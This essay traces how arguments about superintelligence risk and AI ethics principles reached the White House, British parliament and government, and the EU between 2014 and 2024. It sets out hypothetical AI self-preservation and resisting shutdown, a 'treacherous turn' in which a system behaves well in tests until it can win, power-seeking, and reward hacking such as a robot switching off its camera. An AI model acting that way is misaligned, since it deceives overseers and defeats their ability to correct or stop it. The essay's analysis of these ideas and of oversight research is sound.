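# How fast arguments about AI risk and AI ethics reached governments, 2014 to 2024

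## What were the ideas, and what counts as a government taking them up?

Between 2014 and 2024, governments took up two sets of ideas about artificial intelligence (AI) that people outside government had developed. The first is the argument that a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than humans in nearly all intellectual tasks, could escape human control, which could lead to human extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects (an existential risk). Nobody had yet built such an AI. The second is a body of AI ethics principles, which are published lists of values that AI should respect, such as fairness, transparency and accountability. These principles mostly addressed worries about software already in use or close to it.

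### The risk argument

The argument starts from a claim about how quickly machines could improve. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the statistician I. J. Good (1965) imagined a machine that outdoes the cleverest human at every kind of intellectual work. Because designing machines is intellectual work, this machine could design a better one, which could do the same, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good called this process an "intelligence explosion". *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden et al., 2023), a history of the field, quotes the passage, including Good's proviso that people need invent nothing further so long as the machine is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Good did not write his paper as a warning, though. Its abstract opens with the claim that human survival depends on building such a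 machine early.

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, gave the argument its best-known form in *Superintelligence* (2014). Brundage (2015), in *Taking superintelligence seriously*, a review of the book, sets out how Bostrom models the explosion:

growth in intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

Bostrom models the rate at which a system's intelligence grows as optimization power divided by recalcitrance. Optimization power is the effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is the difficulty of improving it further. At first, human engineers supply the effort. Past what Bostrom calls the crossover point, the system supplies most of it, so optimization power rises with the system's own intelligence. If recalcitrance then stays flat, intelligence grows exponentially. If recalcitrance rises in proportion to intelligence, intelligence grows at a constant rate, and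 if recalcitrance rises faster than that, growth slows down.

Early critics disputed different parts of this picture. The economist Robin Hanson replied that innovation is spread over many projects, so no single project could outrun the rest of the world. Katja Grace, a researcher, found surprisingly little evidence that more funding, a stand-in for effort, leads to faster progress. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI scientist, suggested that exponentially growing complexity might stop machines from improving beyond some point. Brundage reports all three objections and concludes that the book leaves the matter open but shows that it deserves study. Bengio later changed his position. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) lists him among the pioneers of AI who have expressed significant concern about existential risk.

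An intelligence explosion would give a machine power without settling what the machine would do with it. To address that question, Bostrom relies on two theses he had already published for specialists in *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom 2012). The orthogonality thesis is that nearly any level of intelligence could in principle go with nearly any final goal. "Intelligence" here means skill at prediction, planning and matching means to ends, and a search for the best plan works the same way whatever the plan is for. A superintelligence's only goal could therefore be to calculate the decimals of pi. Bostrom argues that this holds even if moral truths exist and move every fully rational agent, because a system could plan superbly while lacking whatever faculty it takes to grasp them. The thesis is that such a machine is possible, and it includes no estimate of how likely anyone is to build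 one.

The instrumental convergence thesis is that some intermediate goals help with almost any final goal, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Bostrom lists self-preservation, keeping one's final goals unchanged, better thinking, better technology, and more resources. The pi calculator, for example, can produce more digits with more computers and none once it is switched off, so it has reason to gather hardware and resist shutdown, though its designers gave it neither aim. Even a machine with a modest goal, such as making 32 paperclips, could go on counting them forever, because each recount makes it slightly more certain of the number, unless recounting has some drawback for it. Together, the theses imply that people would matter to such a machine both because they own resources it could use and because they might turn it off.

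Bostrom's "treacherous turn" argument, described in *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an excerpt from the book, is that testing a machine first would not show whether it is safe. A weak system whose goals conflict with ours does best by behaving well until it is strong enough to win, so safe and dangerous systems would both behave well in tests. The argument is unusually awkward for a government because officials who accept it would have to act before there is harm to point to, and discount much of the evidence that might reassure them.

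Thorstad's objection seems to me the most useful for reading official documents, because it separates three claims that people often treat as one. The weakest is that power would help with many goals. A stronger claim is that many agents would pursue power. Agents have several goals and weigh them against each other, which is why most people do not rob banks even though money would help them. The strongest claim, which the existential conclusion needs, is that agents would pursue power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. Thorstad is right that this does not follow from the weakest claim, but part of his evidence is less convincing. He asked a language model whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research, and it refused with sound moral reasons. However, a system planning a treacherous turn would also be expected to give a reassuring answer.

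### The ethics principles and the harms behind them

The ethics principles do not come from a single book. *Artificial Intelligence* (Jobin, Ienca and Vayena, 2019), a survey of guidelines from around the world, found 84 documents, 88% of them released after 2016. According to *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)* (2022), the survey included a text only if an institution issued it in English, German, French, Italian or Greek, its title or description referred to AI or a related notion, and it expressed a moral preference for a defined course of action. The last condition distinguishes a principles document from a report about AI.

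Transparency appears in 73 of the 84 documents, justice and fairness in 68, avoiding harm and responsibility in 60 each, and privacy in 47. No principle appears in all of them, and Jobin and colleagues found that issuers who used the same word often meant different things by it and wanted different things done. *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019), another comparison of guidelines, ranks privacy and fairness joint first, so the ranking depends somewhat on whose documents are counted. Private companies wrote 19 of the 84 and government agencies 18. The list also includes principles from the Future of Life Institute and a report on malicious uses of AI from several organizations, including Bostrom's institute at Oxford. Ideas about AI risk and AI ethics had some authors in common from early on.

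The fears that Jobin and colleagues name as background are lost jobs, misuse by malevolent people, systems for which nobody answers, and bias. Bias had the most famous case. COMPAS is a program from the company Northpointe that scores criminal defendants from 1 to 10 on their risk of reoffending, and judges in Broward County, Florida, used it when deciding whom to release before trial. In May 2016 the news organisation ProPublica published an investigation with a full account of its method, ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*. Its reporters obtained the scores for 2013 and 2014, matched them to court records, and checked who faced new charges within two years. They counted any score of 5 or more as "higher risk". For 7,214 defendants of all races they had two full years of records, and these are the results for the black and white defendants among them:

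| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffended within two years | 1,901 of 3,696 (51%) | 966 of 2,454 (39%) |
| Did not reoffend, but had a higher-risk score | 805 of 1,795 (45%) | 349 of 1,488 (23%) |
| Reoffended, but had a low-risk score | 532 of 1,901 (28%) | 461 of 966 (48%) |
| Had a higher-risk score and did reoffend | 1,369 of 2,174 (63%) | 505 of 854 (59%) |

ProPublica stressed the middle rows, where the program's mistakes hurt black defendants and favoured white ones. Northpointe pointed to the bottom row, where a higher-risk score meant about the same thing whatever the defendant's race. The company called the unequal errors a natural consequence of applying an unbiased rule to groups with different distributions of scores.

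Both sides had their sums right. Let *p* be the share of a group that reoffends, *v* the share of its higher-risk scores that prove correct, and *m* the share of its reoffenders whom the program misses. Then

false positive rate = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − *v*)/*v* × (1 − *m*)

Suppose a program's high-risk flags are correct equally often for two groups, and it misses the same share of reoffenders in each. If the groups reoffend at different rates, the program must wrongly flag different shares of the people who do not reoffend. In Broward County, the ratio of defendants who reoffended to those who did not was about 1.06 for black defendants and 0.65 for white defendants, so a program that met both conditions would still have wrongly flagged black defendants about 1.6 times as often as white defendants. The actual ratio was 1.9. Northpointe's reply therefore accounts for much of the gap, but it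 does not show that the gap is fair. The statistician Andrew Gelman told ProPublica that such a system might be unbiased from the sentencer's point of view and biased from the defendant's.

A later re-analysis, *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019), found that a mistake in how the reporters built their data had raised the overall two-year reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. The percentages in the bottom row are therefore too high, but the mistake barely changes the false positive and false negative rates on which the accusation rested. The case also bears on transparency. According to ProPublica's *Machine Bias*, the scores came from 137 questions and a calculation that Northpointe kept secret, so defendants could not find out how their scores had been produced.

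### Four levels of uptake

People who study how research reaches policy have long described the process as a ladder. In *Climbing the Ladder of Research Utilization*, Landry et al. tested a ladder with six rungs: transmission, cognition, reference, effort, influence and application. They found that the main barrier was the first rung, getting research transmitted at all. Some rungs can't be observed from outside, such as cognition, which happens in an official's head. Four levels that leave a public trace are enough to date what governments did.

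| Level | Test | Near miss that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Mention | Does a text that a public body issued as its own contain a sentence stating the idea? | A witness's evidence in an appendix |
| Acceptance | Strike out every view credited to someone else. Does a sentence remain in which the government holds the idea to be true, or undertakes to act on it? | "Some experts warn that…" |
| Institution | Does a founding document make the idea part of a public body's task, and does that body have staff or a budget? | A body that a minister has only announced |
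| Binding rule | Who must do what, from what date, and what happens if they do not? | A voluntary pledge by companies |

It is hard to decide whether a sentence states the idea itself. For the risk argument, it should describe both an AI that surpasses people in every area and people who can no longer correct or stop it. The sentence need not use the word "superintelligence", but calling AI dangerous is not enough. For the ethics principles, a speech must say what AI systems or their makers should do about fairness, for example, and not just use the word.

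It also matters which part of the state issued a document. The 84 documents include a report by a select committee of the House of Lords, the upper chamber of the British parliament, and such a committee can accept an idea without committing any minister to it. A temporary group, such as the experts the European Commission appointed to write ethics guidelines, passes the institution test only while it exists. Laws usually take effect later than they are adopted, so a careful entry gives both dates. Governments also don't have to take these steps in order, since a legislature can write a rule on a subject before any public body exists for it.

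### When does the clock start?

Studies of the time between an idea and its use can reach the same number while measuring different things, as has happened in medicine. Morris, Wooding and Grant (2011), in *The answer is 17 years, what is the question*, reviewed 23 papers on how long health research takes to reach patients. Several studies arrived at the often-repeated average of 17 years, but one measured the time from original research to implementation, and another from the discovery of a drug to its sale.

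The risk argument has at least as many possible starting dates. Luke Muehlhauser's timeline in *AI Risk & Opportunity* (lukeprog 2012) begins in 1863, when the writer Samuel Butler wanted every machine destroyed before machines gained supremacy. Alan Turing expected in 1951 that machines would at some stage take control. Good proposed in 1970 that an association should consider the implications, and hoped for a thorough discussion of safeguards by 1980. Counting from Butler measures how long a fear takes to reach a government, while counting from Good's 1965 paper, which favoured building the machine, measures the progress of one mechanism. Both of Bostrom's theses were in print in a philosophy journal by 2012. The British publication of *Superintelligence* on 3 July 2014 is the most defensible start for the complete argument, because from then on any official could buy the whole case in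 one volume. It is also among the latest candidates, so using it will make governments look quicker than most other dates would.

The ethics principles pose a different problem, because government agencies wrote 18 of the 84 documents, so publication and official mention sometimes fall on the same day. Even the COMPAS finding had a forerunner, a 2006 study that ProPublica cites and whose method it followed. In that study, Kevin Whiteacre of the Salvation Army examined another risk score among 532 men in a work-release programme and found that it wrongly classed 42.7% of African Americans as high risk, against 27.7% of white men. The starting date has to be chosen before seeing the result, because anyone who picks it afterwards can make a government seem as fast or as slow as they like.

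### What documents cannot prove

A matching phrase shows that officials had encountered an idea, but not where they got it or whether it influenced their decision. If a ministry warns that an advanced AI might prevent people from switching it off, the idea could equally have come from Bostrom, from a film, or from Good, who wrote in 1970 that cutting the power would not be simple because the machine could recommend the appointment of its own operators. An explicit citation narrows the source but leaves the motive open, since officials also cite research to justify decisions they have already made. Better evidence would be a draft that changed after a meeting, or an account written at the time by someone who was present.

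Private influence leaves few records. Many of the ideas that Bostrom and others later published first came up on the Extropians mailing list, which began in 1991 and whose subscribers had agreed to keep the early discussions private. Muehlhauser put the end of the private period at 1998, then conceded that the year was probably wrong after a reader found posts from 1996 and 1997. Unlike a mailing list, a telephone call to a minister's adviser usually has no archive, so the first official mention of an idea gives only the latest date by which it had reached a government.

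## How did governments first answer the superintelligence argument?

In October 2016, a little over two years after Bostrom's book was published, White House officials described how people might lose control of superintelligent machines and concluded that the possibility should have little effect on policy. A committee of British peers was more dismissive in 2018. In September 2021, the UK government wrote that it took the risk seriously and gave its officials two loosely worded tasks. Meanwhile, AI researchers had been restating the argument in terms that engineers and officials could use.

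### From a warning to a research agenda

On the first weekend of 2015 the Future of Life Institute, an organisation that works to reduce existential risks, held a conference for AI researchers in Puerto Rico. It circulated an open letter there and published it on 12 January. More than 150 people signed at first, including the physicist Stephen Hawking, the businessman Elon Musk, the founders of the London AI company DeepMind, and Stuart Russell, co-author of a leading AI textbook. Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wanted a text that would draw signatures both from people who saw superintelligence as an existential risk and from people like the AI researcher Oren Etzioni, who thought such talk was giving the field a bad name.

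The letter's four paragraphs therefore called for research on making AI "robust and beneficial", and superintelligence appeared only in the accompanying twelve-page list of research priorities. The list covers security, verification (checking that a system meets its specification), validity (checking that the specification was right) and control (being able to repair a system that turns out to be wrong). A researcher can work on control without believing that machines will ever outthink people, which is presumably why both camps could sign.

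*Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which Dario Amodei and five colleagues at Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley published in June 2016, went further in the same direction. They wrote that people could discuss accidents productively without bringing in superintelligent agents, and illustrated five problems with a cleaning robot. The robot might knock over a vase to work faster (negative side effects). If it is rewarded for seeing no mess, it might switch off its camera (reward hacking). It should throw out sweet wrappers and keep stray phones, but it cannot ask about every object (scalable oversight). It should experiment with ways of mopping but never put a wet mop in a socket (safe exploration). Habits it learned in a factory might be dangerous in an office (distributional shift).

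Reward hacking and the disaster in Bostrom's argument both happen because the machine does what its designers specified, not what they meant. But none of these robots resists being switched off. The restatement kept the badly specified goal and left out the struggle for control, which made it much easier for a company or a ministry to endorse.

In January 2017, the Future of Life Institute held a conference at Asilomar in California, where participants drew up 23 principles for AI, keeping only those that at least 90% of them supported. Most of the principles concern research culture and ethics, but the last five deal with the longer term. These include strict controls on AI systems that improve themselves, and planning for catastrophic or existential risks in proportion to their expected impact. The principles were not binding, and neither was the resolution California's legislature passed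 in August 2018 supporting all 23 as guiding values.

### What people told the White House

The White House began its own inquiry in May 2016. Its Office of Science and Technology Policy held five public workshops between 24 May and 7 July, in Washington, Seattle, Palo Alto, Pittsburgh and New York, and more than 2,000 people came. The Pittsburgh workshop was about safety and control, and Amodei spoke there. The office also asked the public for written comments and received 161. On 12 October, the National Science and Technology Council, the White House body that coordinates science policy across federal agencies, published the resulting report, *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016).

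The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that studies how to align very capable AI, published extracts from the comments in *White House submissions and report on AI safety*. MIRI chose passages about safety and the long term, so the extracts are good evidence of the range of opinion but a poor guide to how common each view was.

Bostrom, writing for his institute at Oxford, recommended four "shovel ready" research topics. Two of them, scalable oversight and reward hacking, also appear in *Concrete Problems*. The third, value learning, means working out what people want from how they behave, even when they behave irrationally. The fourth, interruptibility, comes closest to his book's argument that almost any agent would try to preserve itself, but in a form that a graduate student could work on. An algorithm trying to maximise its future reward may learn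 that being stopped reduces that reward, and so learn to avoid being stopped. Bostrom's institute and DeepMind had been designing algorithms without that incentive.

MIRI sent two comments. Nate Soares wrote that researchers worried a machine might pursue its programmed goals all too well, a concern that had little to do with films in which a machine becomes conscious and rebels. He nevertheless advised against broad regulation, and wanted technical research and incentives for AI designers to cooperate instead of racing each other. Andrew Critch complained that machine-learning researchers tend to build something and see what happens. He argued that superintelligent machines would require the habits of computer security, where people attack their own systems to find the weaknesses.

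Tim Day of the US Chamber of Commerce in effect answered the film version of the argument, writing that fears of rogue AI assume that machines can acquire a will and consciousness of their own. Bostrom's pi calculator would be dangerous without either, so Day's objection does not answer his argument. Ryan Hagemann of the Niskanen Center, a think tank, made the better objection that nobody had quantified the risk and that officials should not speak as if it were known. He also thought that doomsday scenarios belonged in "science fiction novels and high-school debate clubs".

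The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society for AI researchers, told the White House that most researchers in the field were sceptical about superintelligence as Bostrom's book presents it. The AAAI thought the public had mistaken successes on narrow problems, such as that of DeepMind's Go-playing program AlphaGo, for general intelligence. Yet it was willing to go somewhat further than MIRI on regulation, and asked the government to consider limiting the speed and scale of automated decisions where people could not keep up. It also asked the government to fund a discipline of AI safety engineering.

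Some companies did not share the Chamber's view. Google and its sister company X praised *Concrete Problems*, which Google researchers had helped to write. Ian Goodfellow of OpenAI, then a non-profit AI laboratory, suggested publicly funding research on teaching AI systems what their users value, so that the work could start before serious problems occurred. Manuel Beltran of Boeing wrote that human-level general AI had "dubious benefits and ominous consequences", which is stronger language than anything in MIRI's extracts.

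These people disagreed widely about whether superintelligence was coming, but they largely agreed on what the government should do next, and most wanted some kind of research. According to the National Science and Technology Council, the general view among all commenters was that broad regulation would be unwise at the time.

### The reasoning behind "little impact"

The National Science and Technology Council devoted four paragraphs to superintelligence. They describe an intelligence explosion and then a "dystopian vision" of machines beyond human understanding or control, which could leave humans "no longer in control of their destiny at best and extinct at worst". The Council linked these fears to science fiction and to statements by industry leaders. It judged that long-term concerns "should have little impact on current policy". It considered some attention to the possibility prudent,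 but did not think it should be the main driver of policy.

This assessment rests on two premises, the first about timing. Officials expected general AI, meaning a system at least as capable as a person across the full range of cognitive tasks, to be at least decades away, and in the letter introducing the report they called it "very unlikely" within 20 years, or by 2036. But they also cited a survey by Vincent Müller and Bostrom in which half of the AI researchers who answered thought general AI at least 50% likely by 2040. Someone who held that view could call it very unlikely by 2036 only by putting nearly all of that probability in the last four years. Officials noted that such predictions are highly uncertain and cited a review in which technology forecasts more than ten years ahead rarely did better than a coin flip, which is a reason to distrust confident late dates as well as early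 ones.

Officials' other premise was that the right policies for the near and medium term were "almost exactly the same" whether or not the fears were justified. They said the government should deal with the security, privacy and safety problems that AI already caused, and pay for research on longer-term capabilities and how to manage them. If the premise is true, the same policy is best whatever probability anyone gives to the fears. The dates then hardly matter, and the government can act without first settling the argument about superintelligence.

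The claim fails if there is some precaution that is worth its price only because the fears might be justified. Suppose that a precaution costs *c* whatever happens, that it prevents harm worth *h* if the fears are justified, and that the probability of this is *p*. Then the precaution is worth taking when

*p* × *h* > *c*

Officials were in effect saying that in 2016 there were hardly any precautions to take against superintelligence beyond those they already recommended. The best evidence for their position is that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the groups most worried about the danger, called their recommendations on general AI reasonable. That makes it hard to blame them for doing too little.

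Still, in the same report the National Science and Technology Council wanted more public money for AI research, a policy whose value depends heavily on whether the fears are justified. The government had spent about $1.1 billion on this research in 2015, not counting classified work. The report quoted Jason Furman, the chairman of the president's Council of Economic Advisers, whose biggest worry about AI was that there was not enough of it. Faster progress is good news if the fears are groundless, but if they are justified it also brings the danger closer, and its value then depends on whether safety research keeps up. Huw Price, a philosopher at Cambridge, had made a related point in his comment to the White House. He recalled that Good once guessed that an ultraintelligent machine might be worth a million times as much to the economy as John Maynard Keynes, and then added that "the sign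 is uncertain".

The two cases also call for different amounts of safety research. When *h* is human extinction, even a small *p* justifies spending a lot on a problem like interruptibility. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute had warned officials that profits would keep funding more capable AI, while research on its safety could run short of money. The report's recommendation on basic and long-term research does not mention safety or control. Another recommendation asks AI professionals, safety professionals and their societies to build up AI safety engineering. The AAAI had made much the same request, but it had asked for funding.

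Barack Obama took a similar position that autumn in a *Wired* interview that MIRI quotes. He thought general AI was still "a reasonably long way away", and had told his national security team to worry more about near-term threats. He thought it somewhat prudent to watch for benchmarks that would show general intelligence was approaching. He said that if it was three or five decades off, "our kids, or our grandkids" would see it coming and work out what to do.

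This plan works if the warning comes early enough for people to find a safeguard and put it to use. Neither Obama nor the officials estimated how long that would take. The National Science and Technology Council reported researchers' view that major advances in computer science have taken 15 years or more to get from the laboratory to industrial maturity. If safeguards take as long, people would need at least 15 years' notice. They might get much less in an intelligence explosion, and they would get none from a machine planning a treacherous turn. Waiting is far more sensible if machines improve gradually even after overtaking people. Officials said in a footnote that this was plausible, and much of the case for waiting depends on it.

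They did take monitoring seriously, and asked researchers which milestones would show that general AI was approaching. The researchers gave three kinds of answer: a single system that handles many loosely structured tasks, such as all routine housecleaning; a single method that replaces several specialised ones; and progress on specific technical problems, above all transfer learning, in which a system applies what it has learned to new tasks. For example, a model trained to translate English into Spanish might quickly pick up Chinese and French, or learn to write poetry in Russian. The council's AI subcommittee was to track such milestones and report regularly to senior officials, and companies were to tell the government if a milestone was near.

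In 2020, OpenAI's language model GPT-3 could translate and write verse without separate training for either, so something close to the transfer-learning example arrived within four years. But the officials who asked for regular reports had only three months left in office when they made the request.

### Two committees in the British parliament

Britain's House of Commons Science and Technology Committee published *Robotics and artificial intelligence* (2016) on the same day as the White House report. The committee had started its inquiry that March, after the government failed to produce a short statement of the evidence behind its AI policy. It received 67 written submissions and heard 12 witnesses. One submission came jointly from four organisations concerned with existential risk, including Bostrom's institute and the Future of Life Institute, according to the committee's *Oral evidence*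 (2016).

Early in their report, the MPs quote Hawking and his co-authors, who wrote that dismissing highly intelligent machines as science fiction could be "potentially our worst mistake ever". They treat this warning as part of a debate about the distant future. Much later, in a passage on checking that AI systems work as intended, they describe a "kill switch" that DeepMind was working on with Oxford academics, which would let people interrupt a system repeatedly without the system learning to avoid interruption. This is evidently the interruptibility research that Bostrom had recommended to the White House, but the MPs treat it as quality control rather than as part of the same argument about risk.

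The committee also heard from Owen Cotton-Barratt of Bostrom's institute. The MPs quote him on why nobody could fully explain AlphaGo's play, on making automated decisions transparent, on the privacy of patients' data, and on Britain's lead in studying such questions. Whether he or the MPs chose these subjects, he appears in the report mainly as an expert on problems that AI already posed, although his institute was known for its work on existential risk.

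His institute and its partners had suggested a commission like Mary Warnock's on the ethics of IVF in the early 1980s. The MPs recommended a standing Commission on Artificial Intelligence to examine the social, ethical and legal implications of AI and to advise on any regulation needed to limit its progress. That wording could cover loss of control but doesn't mention it. The think tank Nesta had asked for a similar body for other reasons, so the recommendation is weak evidence that the risk argument had persuaded anyone.

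The House of Lords set up its own AI committee in June 2017. Researchers at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk submitted written evidence. In its report, *AI in the UK*, published in April 2018, the committee wrote that many hopes and fears about AI were "out of kilter with reality". Its members had discussed superintelligent machines, but believed that the real opportunities and risks were "of a far more mundane, yet still pressing, nature". Within days, the Entrepreneurs Network, a London think tank, objected that Stephen Hawking had shared such fears.

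The peers' position is simpler than the White House's and easier to refute. American officials had argued that the government could act sensibly without deciding whether the fears were justified. The peers decided that question, and their summary contains no argument that would still hold if they were wrong.

### Britain's 2021 strategy

British ministers showed little sign of having changed their minds in early 2021. The UK Government's *Government Response to the House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence* (2021), published in February, covered skills, data, public trust and training for regulators at length, and ministers were still considering whether to have a national AI strategy. The strategy they published seven months later was much more direct about the long term.

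The UK Government's *National AI Strategy* (2021) concedes that artificial general intelligence (AGI) may sound like science fiction, but says that concern about AI safety is "by no means restricted to the fringes of the field". A link beside this passage leads to a 2016 magazine article whose title begins "Yes, we are worried about the existential risk". The strategy takes "the firm stance" that government should watch the technology, take the possibility of AGI seriously and steer AI in a "human-aligned direction". A later section opens by saying that the government takes seriously "the long term risk of non-aligned Artificial General Intelligence", meaning AGI whose goals differ from the ones people want it to have.

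The government still focused first on AI that already existed, and most of the strategy is about skills, investment and growth. Ministers also write that AI could transform the world long before any system "wakes up", as if the danger would begin with consciousness. Soares had tried to correct this misunderstanding five years earlier.

Two of the ten actions on governing AI follow from the passage on long-term risk:

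- Action 9 was to coordinate work across government "to accurately assess long term AI safety and risks", including a review of the government's technical expertise and of the value of research infrastructure.
- Action 10 was to find out, together with leading researchers and the national security and defence establishment, how to foresee catastrophic risks and stop them from happening.

A timetable near the front of the UK Government strategy lists these tasks in slightly different words. Officials were to set up "horizon scanning functions" within six months, by about March 2022, to make the government more aware of AI safety. The work on catastrophic risks was to take a year or more, and its stated aim was to learn which public-sector actions could "safely advance AI" as well as reduce those risks. The Office for AI, which the government had created earlier to handle AI policy in general,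 was responsible for Action 9.

Outsiders cannot easily tell whether officials carried out Actions 9 and 10 before 2023, because neither comes with a budget, a number of staff or a promised publication. Officials could fulfil Action 10 by meeting researchers and learning something, without leaving a public trace. Action 1 is easier to check. It was a white paper on regulating AI, due in early 2022, and the government published it in March 2023, about a year late. The government also waited until 2023 to create its first body dedicated to the safety of the most advanced AI, so Actions 9 and 10 probably did not lead quickly to anything large, but this does not prove that officials ignored them.

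### How far the idea had got

The 2015 letter, *Concrete Problems* and the Asilomar principles came from outside government, so they do not count as uptake. The table gives each official response's grade and its lag from July 2014, when *Superintelligence* was published in Britain.

| Official response | Lag in months | Level | Deciding point |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Science and Technology Council, October 2016 | 27 | Mention | Describes loss of control and extinction, then sets them aside |
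| Obama in *Wired*, autumn 2016 | About 27 | None | An interview is not a text issued by a public body |
| House of Commons Science and Technology Committee, October 2016 | 27 | Just short of mention | Very intelligent machines and the kill switch appear in separate passages |
| House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence, April 2018 | 45 | Mention at most | The summary names superintelligence and plays it down |
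| California's resolution, August 2018 | 49 | Acceptance by a state legislature | Supports the principles on existential risk along with all the others |
| UK Government, September 2021 | 86 | Acceptance | The government states the concern as its own and undertakes to act |

Two of these grades are open to dispute. The White House's promise to watch for milestones is not graded as acceptance, although it was a commitment to act. Officials would have wanted early warning of general AI for economic and military reasons even if they thought it harmless, and they made the promise alongside a judgment that the fears should not drive policy. Britain's Office for AI came close to the institution level because it had staff and now had long-term risk among its tasks. It falls short because the government had set it up for other purposes and added this task later.

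The British government's acceptance of the argument is also vaguer than the White House's mention of it. White House officials described what might happen, including extinction, but declined to act on it. British ministers committed to taking the risk of non-aligned AGI seriously, but did not explain in that sentence how such a system would cause harm or why people might be unable to stop it. A promise to take a risk seriously commits a government to very little, and in December 2025 Baroness Lloyd of Effra, answering for the government in the Lords, was still saying that the possibility of AGI and superintelligence "must be taken seriously".

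## How did AI ethics principles become the EU AI Act?

The European Commission proposed the Artificial Intelligence Act, or AI Act, in April 2021, five months before British ministers promised to take the risk of non-aligned AI seriously. Under the bill, authorities could fine companies for selling certain AI systems without human oversight, checked data or proper records. Many of its requirements came from ethics guidelines that an expert group had written for the Commission two years earlier. The Commission could turn this advice into a bill because it is the executive of the European Union (EU) and normally the only EU body that can propose laws. The European Parliament and the member states then took three years to agree on a text, and the Act entered into force on 1 August 2024.

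### A resolution about robots

The European Parliament acted first, voting 396 to 123 on 16 February 2017 for a resolution on civil law rules for robots. The resolution asked the Commission to propose a law on who pays when a robot causes damage. Its annex set out a code of conduct for robotics engineers with four principles: do good, do no harm, respect people's autonomy, and be just. Much of the publicity focused on the resolution's suggestion that the most sophisticated robots might one day have the legal status of "electronic persons".

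The May 2016 draft of this text also included the risk argument, in a clause warning that AI could surpass human intellect within a few decades and challenge humanity's ability to control its creation and to survive. Parliament adopted a much shorter clause, which kept the possibility that AI will surpass human intellect "in the long-term" but left out the warning about control and survival.

The Commission responded in April 2018 with an AI strategy rather than a robot law. The strategy promised investment, preparation for economic change, and an ethical and legal framework. To work on the ethics, the Commission appointed a High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence, which first met in June 2018. The most detailed inside account of the group's work is *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* by its coordinator, Smuha (2019). She had an obvious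 interest in defending the result, but she also records a good deal of disagreement.

### Too many lists

By 2018 there were many lists of AI ethics principles. Denmark, Finland, Germany, the UK, Singapore, Japan, Canada and Dubai were all working on AI ethics, and a company selling across Europe could not tell which list to follow. According to Smuha, the Commission wanted one European framework that built on the existing lists and was more practical.

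The High-Level Expert Group on AI took its starting principles from AI4People, a project led by the philosopher Luciano Floridi, who was also a member of the group. According to the group's *Draft Ethics Guidelines*, AI4People surveyed nine principles from the Commission's standing ethics advisers and 36 from other bodies. Its sources included the Asilomar principles and the five that the House of Lords committee had proposed. AI4People grouped them all under four headings from medical ethics, which Parliament had also used for robotics engineers, and added a fifth, explicability, meaning that people should be able to understand how a system works and find out who is responsible for it.

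Larger surveys found different levels of agreement among the lists. Jobin and colleagues had found no principle common to all 84 of their documents. But when Jessica Fjeld and colleagues at Harvard compared 36 prominent documents in 2020, they found that all of them included a principle related to fairness, and 69% included one related to human control of technology. The results are compatible because Fjeld's team grouped 47 principles into eight broad themes, and a broad theme covers more documents than a narrow one. Agreement on such broad themes commits signatories to little. ProPublica and Northpointe, for example, could both have signed a document in favour of fairness without resolving their dispute over COMPAS.

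### Fifty-two people, nine months

The expert group had 52 members from companies, universities, trade unions, consumer organisations and civil rights groups. It had nine months to write the guidelines and was supposed to work on a second report, on policy and investment, at the same time. Another Commission expert group, on digital technology and labour markets, also had nine months but only nine members. The rules of procedure called for consensus, but any member who disagreed could withhold their signature and publish a dissent.

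The group published its draft on 18 December 2018 and received more than 500 comments in six weeks. Many commenters complained that it mixed up ethics and law. A company might conclude from it that obeying the law was one ethical option among others. In response, the group set up a small legal task force to review the text. The final version defines trustworthy AI as lawful, ethical and robust, and states that the guidelines are not a substitute for regulation. The group also dropped the slogan of trustworthy AI "made in Europe", because commenters wanted the framework to cover any system used in Europe, wherever it came from. The AI Act later took the same approach to foreign suppliers.

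The draft's ten requirements became seven. Eight of them merged into four: human oversight with respect for autonomy, robustness with safety, privacy with data governance, and non-discrimination with "design for all". Transparency and accountability stayed as they were. The seventh requirement, societal and environmental well-being, was new to the list, although the draft had discussed the environment under its general principles.

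The group presented the final guidelines on 8 April 2019, and the Commission adopted a policy paper supporting the seven requirements the same day. By the test used for the superintelligence argument, the lag before acceptance was zero, but only because the Commission had ordered the text and had already seen it. The policy paper was still unusual. Smuha counts about 700 active expert groups at the Commission and writes that their reports rarely receive one.

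The guidelines also came with a voluntary list of questions that developers could use to check their own systems. In *Europe's Quest For Ethics In Artificial Intelligence*, Renda (2019), a member of the group, presented the planned trial of this list as the main advance on earlier principles, which had never been tested. The trial ran from 26 June to 1 December 2019, and a revised list followed in July 2020, according to the European Commission's official project page, *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019).

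A parallel international effort reached agreement faster, but in less detail. In May 2019 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, published AI principles that its 36 members and six other states adopted. The principles closely resemble the EU guidelines because, according to Smuha, several people sat on both expert groups and the Commission took part in the OECD's. A month later the G20 countries, including China and Russia, supported principles drawn from the OECD text. In November 2021 the 193 members of UNESCO, the United Nations body for education, science and culture, adopted a recommendation on AI ethics that opposes the use of AI for social scoring and mass surveillance. Neither the OECD principles nor the UNESCO recommendation is binding. The OECD's most direct influence on the AI Act is in the definition of an AI system,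 which EU lawmakers aligned closely with the OECD's own.

### Who removed the red lines?

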